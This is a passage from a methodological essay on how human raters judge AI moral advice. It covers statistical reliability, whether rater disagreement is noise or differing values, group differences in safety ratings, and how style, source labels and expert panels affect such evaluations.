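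Accounting for variation between scenarios matters more when one system's lead comes from a few of them. Suppose system A's advice scores three points higher than B's on two dilemmas and the same on the other 18, so that its average lead is 0.3 points. With enough raters, this lead would be highly significant in an analysis that ignores scenarios. Treating the 20 differences as a sample gives a standard error of 0.21 points, so the lead isn't significant. Leaving out one of the two dilemmas reduces the lead to 0.16 points.

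Researchers can check whether one system's lead depends on a few scenarios by publishing the difference between systems for every scenario and recalculating the result with each scenario left out in turn. If the lead depends on two dilemmas about money, for example, the next study should include more dilemmas about money. Repeating the same 20 dilemmas with new raters would reproduce the lead, including any part of it that came from luck in the choice of dilemmas. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that replications use new items as well as new participants, and often more items than the original study.

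## Disagreement as error and as a difference of moral view

Suppose ten raters all give one piece of advice a 4 but split over another, with five 1s and five 7s. Both pieces average 4. Krippendorff's alpha for these 20 ratings is −0.06, slightly worse than chance. A researcher who looked only at alpha might discard the data, but all ten raters may have been sure of their judgments of the second piece, five that it was terrible and five that it was excellent.

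### The argument from low agreement

The case for treating low agreement as bad measurement has four steps:

1. A rating measures the quality of a response, which is the same whoever reads it.
2. If two raters give a response different scores, at least one of them is wrong.
3. When raters often disagree, many of their scores are therefore wrong.
4. A panel that is often wrong is a poor measuring instrument.

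This argument works for the two neurologists in Landis and Koch's example, because a patient either has multiple sclerosis or doesn't. For moral advice, the first premise is doubtful. One rater may care most about honesty between spouses and another about financial independence, so both can read the advice about the hidden trust fund carefully and still score it differently. People who believe moral questions have right answers can accept this too, because if a study asks how useful raters find the advice, two different scores can both be accurate reports.

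In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) follow the philosopher John Rawls in expecting differences of moral view to be permanent in modern societies. They call a moral disagreement reasonable when both sides hold coherent views compatible with basic liberal values, such as tolerance and respect for individual rights.

People's different moral views don't necessarily explain a particular disagreement, since careless reading or a vague question can produce the same spread of scores. Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES chatbot safety dataset to record differences of opinion, which they deliberately avoided calling bias. They still write that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from noise.

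Ordinary quality checks can mistake a difference of moral view for error. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of the DICES ratings, treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign of poor work. The researchers inspected suspicious answers by hand before excluding 31 raters. Without that inspection, the disagreement check would remove people with uncommon moral views along with careless raters.

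### Asking the same person twice

A researcher has to ask the same person again to find out whether a score reflects a settled view. If the ten raters in the example have settled views, the same five will give the advice a 1 next week. If each rater picked 1 or 7 at random, the chance that all ten would repeat their scores is 1 in 1,024. Asking new raters wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because they would probably split about evenly in both.

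Krippendorff called a rater's agreement with their own earlier ratings "stability", to distinguish it from agreement between raters and from accuracy against a known standard. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that measuring stability takes time and money, and that longer sessions make raters more careless. This may be why few researchers measure it. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 relevant papers that reported stability.

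Repeated ratings also split the remainder in the variance analysis, which is 1.1 in the hypothetical study:

remainder = rater's lasting reaction to the response + passing noise

When a rater scores a response twice, the quality of the response, the rater's severity and the lasting reaction are the same both times. They cancel when the researcher subtracts one score from the other, which leaves only the noise from the two sittings:

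variance of (first score − second score) = 2 × noise variance

If the differences have a variance of 1.08, the noise variance is 0.54 and lasting reactions account for the other 0.56. Across all 40 responses, the correlation between a rater's scores in the two sittings would then be (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.56) / 2.0, or 0.73, so each rater is fairly consistent. The raters still disagree a great deal with one another, and the reliability of one rater is only 0.20 for absolute scores.

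Lasting reactions still make the panel's average less precise, because another ten people would have different ones, so the earlier calculations of panel size still apply. For the same reason, asking the same people to score a response again is a poor way to improve the average. The standard error is 0.36 points if ten people score a response twice, but 0.28 if 20 people score it once.

A researcher needs only enough repeat ratings to estimate the noise. If each of 40 raters rescored two of their ten responses, the 80 extra ratings would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.76 around a noise variance of 0.54.

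### How often people change their moral judgments

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked participants about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each sacrifice from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas with the characters' names changed. The analysis covers the 288 people who completed both sittings and passed the attention checks.

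| Dilemma | Correlation between sittings (95% interval) | Changed their score | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 (0.54–0.69) | 55% | 16% (12–21%) |
| Gas | 0.55 (0.47–0.63) | 56% | 20% (16–26%) |
| Footbridge | 0.72 (0.66–0.77) | 48% | 10% (7–14%) |
| Transplant | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 30% | 8% (5–11%) |
| Expedition | 0.66 (0.59–0.72) | 55% | 16% (12–21%) |
| Baby | 0.74 (0.68–0.79) | 51% | 12% (9–16%) |
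| Overall | 0.66 (0.58–0.72) | 49% | 14% |

When people changed a score, they moved it by an average of 1.9 points. More than half of them crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma. In the transplant dilemma, few people changed their score, yet the correlation was fairly low, probably because most people gave similar scores and low variation between people reduces the correlation.

A correlation of 0.66 means that about 34% of the variation between people's scores for the same dilemma was temporary noise. In the hypothetical study, the variance between raters of one response is 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6, and 34% of that is 0.54, the noise variance assumed above. The confidence interval for the correlation would give a noise variance between 0.45 and 0.67. If moral advice resembles these dilemmas, what earlier sections called the remainder is roughly half noise and half lasting disagreement.

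The true share of noise may be somewhat higher. Each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so any effect of that order would have looked like a stable opinion. Rewording a dilemma might also shift answers that are otherwise stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers need to test the same people with both wordings to measure the extent of such shifts, and that giving different wordings to different people isn't enough.

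Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The larger of their two studies had 52 people in the analysis, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including two presentations of each of six repeated cases. When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time. In the three controversial cases, they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time. (The abstract gives a range of 10% to 18% across both studies, but no case in the tables exceeds about 14%.)

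People who depart from their usual choice 14% of the time contradict themselves more often than that. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, two answers by the same person to the same controversial case would differ about 20% of the time, and answers by two different people would differ 40% to 50% of the time.

Dividing people's rate of disagreement with themselves by their rate of disagreement with others gives 0 if everyone has a settled view and 1 if people are no closer to their own earlier answers than to someone else's. For scores, the same ratio using squared differences is 1 minus the correlation between sittings.

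| Study | Task | People | Disagree with themselves | Disagree with each other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Score six dilemmas | 288 | Scores, so from the correlation | Scores, so from the correlation | 0.34 |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Choose a patient, controversial cases | 52 | About 20% | 40–50% | 0.41–0.46 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Label texts as offensive or not | 16 | 25.6% | 31.7% | 0.81 |
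| Abercrombie and colleagues | All four labelling tasks | 16 | 25.8% | 33.3% | 0.77 |

On this measure, more than half of the disagreement over the dilemmas and the kidneys was lasting. Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators, who labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart, disagreed with themselves nearly as often as with each other. That study used only 50 texts per task, chosen because they had divided earlier annotators, so the ratio is rough and may not apply to ordinary texts. Still, the result suggests that a dispute about offensiveness is not necessarily a clash of values.

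### What a changed or unchanged answer means

People sometimes change an answer for good reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong expected such changes to last, so they brought 241 of their participants back for a third session to check. People who had changed a score between the first two sessions were more likely to change it again. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind. This is fairly good evidence that reasoned changes were a minority, although someone still working through a hard case could also change their score twice.

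*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of kidney allocation, found some changes that look less random. It analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, and they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models for two sessions agreed less the longer the gap between the sessions. The trend was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12), but pure noise wouldn't produce it, because noise doesn't grow with the time between sessions.

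Many participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them, and that their choices alone can't show which. Researchers would have to ask them for their reasons.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the instability in the study by Boerstler and colleagues. In the controversial cases, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds over the others. Their answers were also less stable when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. A person torn between two patients has a consistent view, but a forced choice makes it look inconsistent, whereas on a seven-point scale the same person could answer 4, the midpoint, every time.

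A rater's stable answer may reflect how they interpret the question rather than a moral view. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar pairs of AI responses were. For similarity of meaning, alpha between annotators was only 0.33, but individual annotators were highly consistent when they saw the same pairs again in reverse order. They probably had different standards for what counts as the same meaning. The different readings of "useful" that Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledged could likewise produce consistent disagreement.

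Abercrombie and colleagues proposed interpreting agreement between raters together with each rater's agreement with their own earlier labels. If raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item is probably subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters' work is poor. But when two postdoctoral researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their labels had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Repeated ratings can measure how much disagreement lasts, but researchers don't yet have a proven way to explain the disagreement on a particular item.

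### Differences between groups of raters

If lasting disagreement reflects people's experiences and values, it may correlate with traits such as age or ethnicity. DICES-350 is well suited to testing this because all 104 raters judged every conversation. They were 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial Americans.

Homan and colleagues' 2023 analysis opens with a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

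| Groups | Called it unsafe | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White raters | 70% and 36% | 34 points | 7 to 60 |
| Generation X or older and Generation Z | 67% and 55% | 12 points | −11 to 34 |
| Women and men | 61% and 55% | 6 points | −13 to 25 |

Only the difference between Black and White raters is clearly larger than chance would explain, and its size is very uncertain. The researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration. If opinion were evenly divided on all 350 conversations and the groups held identical views, about seven conversations would still show a gap this large by chance, so a researcher who searched the dataset for large gaps would find some that reflected no real difference. The history of lynching nevertheless makes a real difference very plausible here.

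Even in this example, much of the disagreement is between raters of the same ethnicity. Two Black raters picked at random would differ on whether to call the conversation unsafe about 42% of the time, and two White raters about 46%. A Black rater and a White rater would differ about 55% of the time. Knowing a rater's ethnicity therefore helps to predict their answer, but not very much.

Homan and colleagues' full analysis covered 252 raters from the United States and India and all 1,340 DICES conversations. They found strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Averaging by each characteristic separately would miss these effects. Indigenous and South Asian raters responded especially strongly to how harmful a conversation was. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the finding about them could depend heavily on a few individuals.

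Groups may also differ in how much their members agree, but which group agrees most depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues report that Latine raters agreed most by an inter-rater reliability coefficient, while White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. The kappa paradox could produce this result if White raters gave one answer, such as "safe", more often than Latine raters did.

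Davani and colleagues' D3CODE dataset extends the comparison to 21 countries. They found substantial differences between world regions in what people consider offensive, and linked these differences to raters' moral values, such as how much they care about loyalty or purity. The data can show that regions differ over thousands of comments, but with as few as three raters per region for a comment, they give very little evidence of how a region views any one of them.

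### How many raters a group needs

A group's average score for one response has the same standard error as the average from any other panel of the same size. With the variances in the hypothetical study, it is √(1.6 / number of raters in the group). The 95% margin of error is about 0.8 points with 10 raters, 0.5 with 25 and 0.25 with 100.

Comparing two groups takes more people because both averages are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs approximately:

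raters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance per rater / d²

The variance per rater depends on what the researcher compares. For scores of one response, it is 1.6. For a rater's average over ten responses, it is 0.5 + 1.1/10, or 0.61, because the 0.5 from severity doesn't shrink with more responses. For a rater's preference between two systems over five pairs, it is 0.2 + 2 × 1.05/5, or 0.62. In the table, both groups judge the same responses.

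| True difference between groups | One response | Average of ten responses | Preference between systems, five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25 per group | 10 per group | 10 per group |
| 0.5 points | 100 per group | 38 per group | 39 per group |
| 0.3 points | 279 per group | 106 per group | 108 per group |

A panel of 40 people, split into two equal groups, could detect a difference of about 0.7 points or more between the groups' overall averages. Detecting a gap like the one between Black and White raters (36% against 70%) takes about 30 people per group, so DICES-350 is close to large enough. Detecting a gap of 45% against 55% takes about 390 per group.

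These numbers are for one planned comparison. Five ethnic groups make ten pairs, and on average one pair in 20 will show a significant difference by chance. Dividing the groups further by gender and age adds comparisons and leaves fewer raters in each group.

The Bayesian multilevel models that Homan and colleagues used reduce this problem by pulling the averages of small groups towards the overall average. In a simple version, the model keeps this fraction of a group's observed difference:

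number of raters / (number of raters + variance per rater / variance between groups)

Suppose the variance between groups is 0.1 and the variance per rater is 0.61. If a group of ten raters scores one point below everyone else, the model keeps 10 / (10 + 6.1), or 62%, of the difference. With 100 raters, it keeps 94%. Shrinking the difference keeps researchers from exaggerating the views of a few people, but it also understates a small group's view if that view really is unusual.

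### AI models on questions that divide people

Disagreement among people also affects how well an AI model can represent them. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", with an average of 32 human verdicts on each. They asked AI models for the same number of verdicts, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable. If the shares were 60% for people and 90% for a model, the gap would be 0.3.

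The models matched people closely on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. When opinion was almost evenly divided, the average gap between models and people was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for a mixed group from several companies. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

Some of this follows from how the gap is calculated. Even a model with the same distribution of opinion as the commenters would show a gap of about 0.10 on an evenly divided dilemma, because the comparison uses only 32 verdicts from the model and 32 from the commenters. A model that always gave one verdict would have a gap of 0.5 on the same dilemma, but only 0.05 on one where 95% of people agreed with it. The observed gaps lie between these values. They show that the models' answers varied much less than people's did, but not necessarily that the models reasoned badly about hard cases.

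The models' reasons were also narrower. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Asking a model to answer as a person of a given age and gender brought its verdicts no closer to people's than plain prompting of the GPT models did. But giving it sets of values that people had used on similar topics improved alignment by 64.3%.

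Russo and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, so the size of the gap may differ for current ones. Their human data come from volunteers who could read each other's comments. The data contain no planned repeats, so nobody knows how much of the division on each dilemma would remain if the same people answered again.

### Combining the scores of a divided panel

Averaging the ratings is the usual choice, and it suits a study of which of two systems people rate higher overall. Lasting disagreement makes the average less precise but doesn't bias it. But averaging makes the two responses at the start of this section look identical. A company might reasonably prefer the advice that everyone finds mediocre to the advice that half its users find appalling, or the reverse if users can choose between several answers.

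Publishing the whole distribution solves that problem if each response has enough ratings. However, noise widens the distribution. In the hypothetical study, raters' scores for one response have a standard deviation of 1.26 points, but their settled opinions have a standard deviation of 1.03. Some of the 1s and 7s will come from people who would give a less extreme score if they rated the response again.

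Weighting by group is appropriate when the panel's make-up differs from the population's, or when one group has more at stake. The weights can decide the result. Among the Black and White raters of the lynching conversation, the weighted share of unsafe ratings is 53% if the two groups count equally, and 43% if White raters count for 80% and Black raters for 20%. Population weights estimate what the public thinks. Equal weights prevent a large group from outvoting a small one, which makes sense if the small group would suffer most of the harm. But weighting reduces precision. With the 80–20 weights, these 48 raters provide about as much information as 37 equally weighted ones. Both groups are also divided internally, so a group's average doesn't represent the view of all its members, whatever weights are used.

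All three methods describe opinion, and a majority can be morally mistaken. Schuster and Kilov distinguish two possible reasons for a person to accept a pooled judgment they disagree with. The judgment is probably correct, or it came from a fair political procedure, as an election result does.

The usual argument that pooled judgments are probably correct is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each rater is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than one rater. With 25 raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further. Researchers can check crowd workers' labels for blurry faces against clear photographs, but they have no such check for a disputed moral question, so they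 can't tell whether each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

Test-retest data can give only a minimum rate of error in moral judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that two incompatible judgments of the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. If 14% of people's judgments cross the midpoint between sittings, at least 7% of all judgments across the two sittings must be on the wrong side, assuming there is a right one. The share could be higher, because people can be wrong both times.

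Expert ratings don't settle whether a disagreement is an error or a difference of moral view, because experts disagree among themselves. In DICES-350, a safety expert's verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of those the expert called the conversation unsafe while the crowd called it safe. The crowd may have missed real dangers, or the experts, who also wrote the company's rating guidelines, may have applied a stricter standard than the public wants.

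Schuster and Kilov conclude that crowdsourced judgments give people neither kind of reason to accept an AI system's decisions on controversial moral questions. Their argument is about AI that makes decisions affecting whole societies, such as which patients receive treatment, not about studies of which advice people find useful.

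## Validity: what a reliable panel can still get wrong

Suppose the two systems in the hypothetical study give equally good advice, but raters score system A 0.3 points too high because its prose is more polished. Reliability coefficients wouldn't reveal this problem, because a preference that raters share counts as a real difference between responses. With ten ratings, the reliability of absolute scores even rises slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73.

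### Bias and variance

The result of a study has three parts:

result = true value + bias + noise

Noise differs each time the researcher repeats the study with new raters, and averages zero over many repetitions. Bias is the error that stays the same. The squared error of one study is therefore:

(bias + noise)² = bias² + 2 × bias × noise + noise²

Over many repetitions, the middle term averages zero because noise does, and the average of noise² is the variance. That leaves:

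expected squared error = bias² + variance

Adding raters reduces only the variance. The table is for the case where the true difference between the systems is zero, polish adds 0.3 points and each rater judges five pairs. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error. The results apply only to the study's 20 scenarios.

| Raters | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Typical error |
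|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.30 |

The interval still includes the true value of zero in about a third of studies with 40 raters but almost never in studies with 400, so the larger study is more likely to mislead. Adding scenarios doesn't help either if system A's prose is polished in all of them.

### Four things a rater might be judging

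The 0.3 points are an error if the researcher claims that system A has better moral judgment. If the study measures usefulness, some of the points may be deserved, because clear writing makes advice easier to use.

A system might tell the man with the hidden trust fund, in warm and confident prose, to keep the secret and explain how. A rater could find this advice useful because it is practical, agree with it, and trust the adviser, yet the advice could still be morally bad.

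| What the rater judges | Question | What can raise the score without better moral advice |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Would this help the person who asked? | Clear steps, even towards a bad end |
| Agreement | Do I share the conclusion? | The rater's existing opinion, or persuasive writing |
| Trustworthiness | Would I rely on this adviser? | A confident tone or signs of expertise |
| Moral correctness | Is this the right thing to do? | Any of the above, since raters have no answer key |

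Dillion and colleagues were careful about this in their title, which refers to "perceived moral expertise".

A rater's agreement with a model's advice is especially hard to interpret, because the rater may have already held the view or may have adopted it while reading. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its ethical advice is good. A later article in the magazine, *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, describes a 2023 study in which people who read a model's advice tended to follow it but didn't believe it had swayed them. Researchers can check whether raters already held a view by asking for their verdict before they read any advice.

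Trust has a similar weakness. According to the same article, a 2023 review of many studies found that people are more likely to take advice from someone who seems expert, whether or not they are. Real experts don't necessarily give better advice, either. In experiments with a word-search game, players coached by top scorers did no better than those coached by low scorers.

### Does style explain the preference for AI answers?

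Aharoni and colleagues tried to make GPT-4's passages look more like the students'. They limited GPT-4's answers, which were originally much longer, to 600 characters. They also deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost every GPT-4 answer, corrected the grammar of both sets, and varied the line spacing to disguise differences in length. GPT-4's passages were still 25% longer on average. After learning that a computer had written half the passages, 70% of raters said the two kinds differed in length, and 70% said they differed in word choice.

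The reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, appeared in the same journal in November 2025. The original study can't rule out style as the explanation, because GPT-4's passages differed from the students' in both style and content. Aharoni and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a writer means.

Style alone doesn't explain one of their results very well. Five of the ten acts harmed someone, like the armed robbery, and five only broke a convention, like wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4's median lead was 0.9 for the harmful acts and 0.4 for the breaches of convention, on a scale where 5 would mean choosing GPT-4 every time. Better prose alone should have helped GPT-4 about equally with both, unless its prose stood out more when it wrote about harm.

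In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) deliberately changed the style of AI answers. They collected yes-or-no verdicts and short justifications for 60 scenarios from people and from two old GPT-3.5 models. Other people then said whether they agreed with each answer and guessed who had written it. Raters agreed more with the models than with people in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a person off a footbridge to save five others, but more with people on everyday questions without moral stakes.

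The researchers next had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors. A new group of 77 raters showed no preference for the models in the difficult dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues conclude that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The preference for AI answers was statistically significant only for the newer of the two models, but the researchers rewrote the older model's answers, which reduced an advantage that was already small and uncertain. The length of an answer and its typing errors affected whether raters thought a person had written it, but had no detectable effect on agreement. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", predicted disagreement, but those words are part of the argument as well as the style.

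The Decoder reports that in Dillion and colleagues' study, GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) had already examined moral language and complexity as possible reasons why models' arguments persuade people.

Meincke and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate one of Appiah's replies, and in their main experiment raters who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice only 53.7% of the time. That small lead fits with the idea that style accounts for much of the larger leads in other studies. But the lead could also be small because a professional columnist is a stronger opponent than a first-year student, and they cite earlier work that found similar results without a style sample. They acknowledge that their raters judged the substance of the advice and its delivery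 together.

Overall, it is plausible that style contributes to the preference for AI answers, but these studies don't show how much.

### What a label does to the same advice

The effect of knowing the source is much better established. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 people to three groups, and each person considered five dilemmas. One group chose between a human expert and an AI without seeing any advice. The other two groups read advice from both, but only one of them saw labels identifying the source.

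| Group | People | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any advice | 219 | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Saw both pieces, labelled | 211 | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Saw both pieces, unlabelled | 212 | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that a change of question may explain some of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2%. The first group said whom they would rather receive advice from, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. A person could find the AI's text more useful and still prefer to consult a human, so the drop does not by itself show that people become more willing to take AI advice once they have seen how good it is.

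The comparison between the labelled and unlabelled groups doesn't have this problem. Both groups answered the same question about the same texts, and the labels moved about 7% of choices towards the human. The groups also scored each piece of advice from 1 to 7. With labels, Appiah's advice scored 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's. Without them, it scored 0.11 points lower, which wasn't a significant difference. The labels shifted the gap by 0.39 points in Appiah's favour (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.57), more than the 0.3 points assumed for polish in the hypothetical study.

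A researcher measuring the quality of the advice should hide the AI labels from raters, but a company that will tell its customers they are talking to an AI should show the labels, because it also needs to know how customers will react to them.

The unlabelled result is also less decisive than 1,060 choices might suggest, because results varied widely between dilemmas. Allowing for that variation, the interval for new dilemmas of the same kind is roughly 46% to 62%, so GPT-4's advice may not have an overall lead.

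The content of the advice clearly mattered in some cases. In four dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice than before. These included whether to move unattended beach gear and whether to pay admission to a Confederate historical site. Appiah had told the letter-writers plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

Removing the labels works only if raters don't guess the source. Before Aharoni and colleagues mentioned computers, only seven of their 286 raters suspected that a machine had written any of the passages. Raters who are more familiar with AI prose may be more suspicious. Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them. This could also be because people assume that a human wrote the answers they like. Researchers should therefore ask raters at the end who they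 thought had written the responses.

### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of one quality raises a person's ratings of others. In *Reevaluating the beautiful is moral stereotype* (2025), making a person look more attractive raised ratings of their sociability and moral character. Ratings of vanity hardly changed, so participants weren't giving higher scores on everything. Similarly, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, people who were led to think of an AI as highly intelligent also expected it to be more moral.

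Written arguments can also change several ratings at once. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), people who read an AI's argument for a policy rated the policy as smarter (by 2.9 points), more compassionate (4.7) and more ethical (3.1) than a control group did. Arguments written by people had almost identical effects. A good argument could give readers reasons for all three opinions, so this isn't necessarily a halo effect. But a researcher who saw only the higher ethics rating couldn't tell whether readers had learned something about ethics or had just come to like the policy.

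Aharoni and colleagues' ten quality questions show the same difficulty. Raters who favoured GPT-4 on one quality tended to favour it on the others, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.824. This coefficient measures the consistency of questions instead of raters, and for questions with similar variances it follows the Spearman-Brown formula. With ten questions, it implies an average correlation between any two of about:

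0.824 / (10 − 9 × 0.824) = 0.32

Ten questions with that correlation carry about as much information as 2.6 unrelated ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.32), by the design-effect formula). Aharoni and colleagues took the alpha as a sign of good reliability and averaged the answers into one quality score. A halo effect would also produce a high alpha, as would a real connection between qualities such as fairness and trustworthiness.

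Any halo effect was far from complete. The table shows how many more of the ten pairs raters awarded to GPT-4 than to the student, on average.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, out of 10 pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Rater agrees more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Better person | 1.08 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 |

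GPT-4's lead was more than twice as large for intelligence as for virtue, and it had no lead in compassion. "People thought GPT-4 reasoned more intelligently" is therefore a better summary of the study than "people thought GPT-4 was morally superior", although the data give some support to both.

Giving each rater only one of the questions would stop a person's rating for intelligence from influencing their rating for virtue. But polished prose could still raise the ratings on every question by giving all the raters a better general impression.

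### Measuring the effect of style

To measure that effect, the researcher has to vary style and content separately. In the hypothetical study, an editor could rewrite each of system A's responses in system B's style, and the reverse. Each scenario then has four responses instead of two. For half of the 200 pairs, raters see both responses in their original style, and for the other half they see both in the exchanged style. If A's style is worth more than B's, the average differences are:

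original styles: A − B = content effect + style effect

exchanged styles: A − B = content effect − style effect

The content effect is half the sum of the two averages, and the style effect is half their difference. If the original versions differ by 0.3 points and the exchanged versions by −0.3, the content effect is zero and style accounts for the whole 0.3-point lead. The design needs no extra ratings. Both effects have a standard error of about 0.12 points if raters vary about as much in their preference for a style as in their preference for a system.

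The rewriting has to leave the advice unchanged, which is difficult. Nature Asia describes a 2026 study in which three AI models rewrote thousands of texts, and 87% of the new versions scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. Even a high score may not be enough for moral advice, because changing "you should tell her" to "you might tell her" alters the verdict. The researcher therefore needs people to compare the versions before the study begins.

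### Whether experts solve the problem

Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that the expert group in the pilot study was "probably the gold standard". The experts may well have noticed flaws that other raters missed, but they answered the same question about usefulness as everyone else and were not asked to look for errors in the reasoning. Those who scored single pieces of advice gave 37% of the pieces a 6 or 7, which is evidence that ethicists and clergy found such advice useful.

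The pilot study also doesn't show that the panels had different preferences. Only the Prolific users' preference for GPT-4 was significant, but that doesn't make the differences between panels significant. In the published models, Prolific users differ from students by 0.37 in log-odds (standard error about 0.23) and from experts by 0.22 (standard error about 0.48). Both differences could easily be due to chance.

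Philosophers also disagree about whether moral expertise exists. Some argue that it does, because ethicists know the arguments and can notice a missing consideration or a bad inference. Others object that nobody can check ethicists' verdicts independently. Schuster and Kilov discuss MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments of cases. Ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories, but MedEthEx couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so the most it could offer was an approximation of one person's advice.

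Recent work treats moral expertise as an unsettled issue. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible, which itself needs defending. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) recruited scholars who had published in bioethics to test whether followers of different moral theories reach the same judgments about traffic scenarios.

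When experts disagree, a small panel can over-represent one view by chance. Suppose ethicists are evenly divided between two schools of thought. A random panel of six will include five or six members of the same school about 22% of the time. The problem is smaller if the experts assess the reasoning instead of the verdict, because people who reject a conclusion can still recognise a good argument for it.

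Cost is the other difficulty. The next table compares panels in which each person rates five pairs and is paid what Terwiesch and Meincke paid, $15 for a member of the public and $250 for an expert. It assumes that experts' ratings are as noisy as other people's, but that experts are less impressed by polish.

| Panel | Cost | Bias from polish | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
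| 40 members of the public | $600 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 400 members of the public | $6,000 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 4 experts | $1,000 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 8 experts | $2,000 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 8 experts | $2,000 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 24 experts | $6,000 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Eight experts who ignored style completely would be more accurate than a public panel of any size. Four such experts would be less accurate than 40 members of the public and would cost more. If polish impressed experts as much as it impresses the public, hiring them for this purpose would waste money. None of the studies above measured how much style affects experts, so a researcher who plans to rely on experts should first test a few of them on answers whose styles have been exchanged.

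### What the raters never see

Even raters with perfect judgment can assess only the responses in front of them. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Almost all used scenarios that already highlighted the morally relevant facts. Only one required a model to find those facts in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model would request more information when it was needed.

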